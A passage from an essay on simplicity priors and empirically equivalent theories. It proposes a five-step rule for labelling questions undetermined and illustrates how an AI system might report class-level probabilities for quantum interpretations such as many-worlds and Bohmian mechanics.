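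This works only if the add-ons disagree. Young proves that under some kinds of training, separately trained systems converge on the same answer while the real uncertainty stays the same. If every add-on learned from the same simplicity prior, they might all give A1 a probability of 0.792, and the system would commit to A1. Designers would have to build some of the add-ons with different description languages to show that the answer depends on the language.

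### A practical rule

These arguments suggest some checks to make before calling a question undetermined.

1. Look for an experiment on which the theories disagree, including experiments that are too expensive or too difficult today. If there is one, the question is merely open, and the report should name the experiment.
2. Check that the theories make different claims. If they differ only as kilograms differ from pounds, merge them.
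3. Check whether the answer changes with the way the class's weight is divided. For anything observable it doesn't, so a single number is fine.
4. Look for reasons that don't depend on the language. One theory may entail the other, tested laws may extend to the case, as they do to yesterday, or one theory may be shorter in every language of a family stated in advance. If so, report the ranking and the reason for it.
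5. If none of this settles the matter and two defensible languages rank the theories differently, mark the question undetermined.

Alongside that label, the report should give the probability of the whole class, because data support it and can still change it. It should also name the theories in the class and describe two languages that rank them differently, so that readers can see what the disagreement depends on. A range of probabilities is also useful if the report lists the languages used to produce it. If someone has to make a decision, the report should state whether the choice depends on the undetermined part and, if so, at what probability the better option changes.

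An AI system can follow this rule and still use exact probabilities internally. It has to divide the weight within a class somehow to do its calculations, and no division makes its forecasts worse. The software that presents its answers could then convert these probabilities into class weights.

Suppose such a system gives a probability of 0.1 to theories of physical collapse and divides the other 0.9 between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics in equilibrium (these figures are invented). If a user asks whether many-worlds is true, the system could reply that either many-worlds or Bohmian mechanics is correct with probability 0.9, and that searches for the X-rays that collapse would produce could change this figure. It would add that the choice between the two is undetermined, because a language built on waves ranks many-worlds higher and a language built on particles ranks Bohmian mechanics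 higher.
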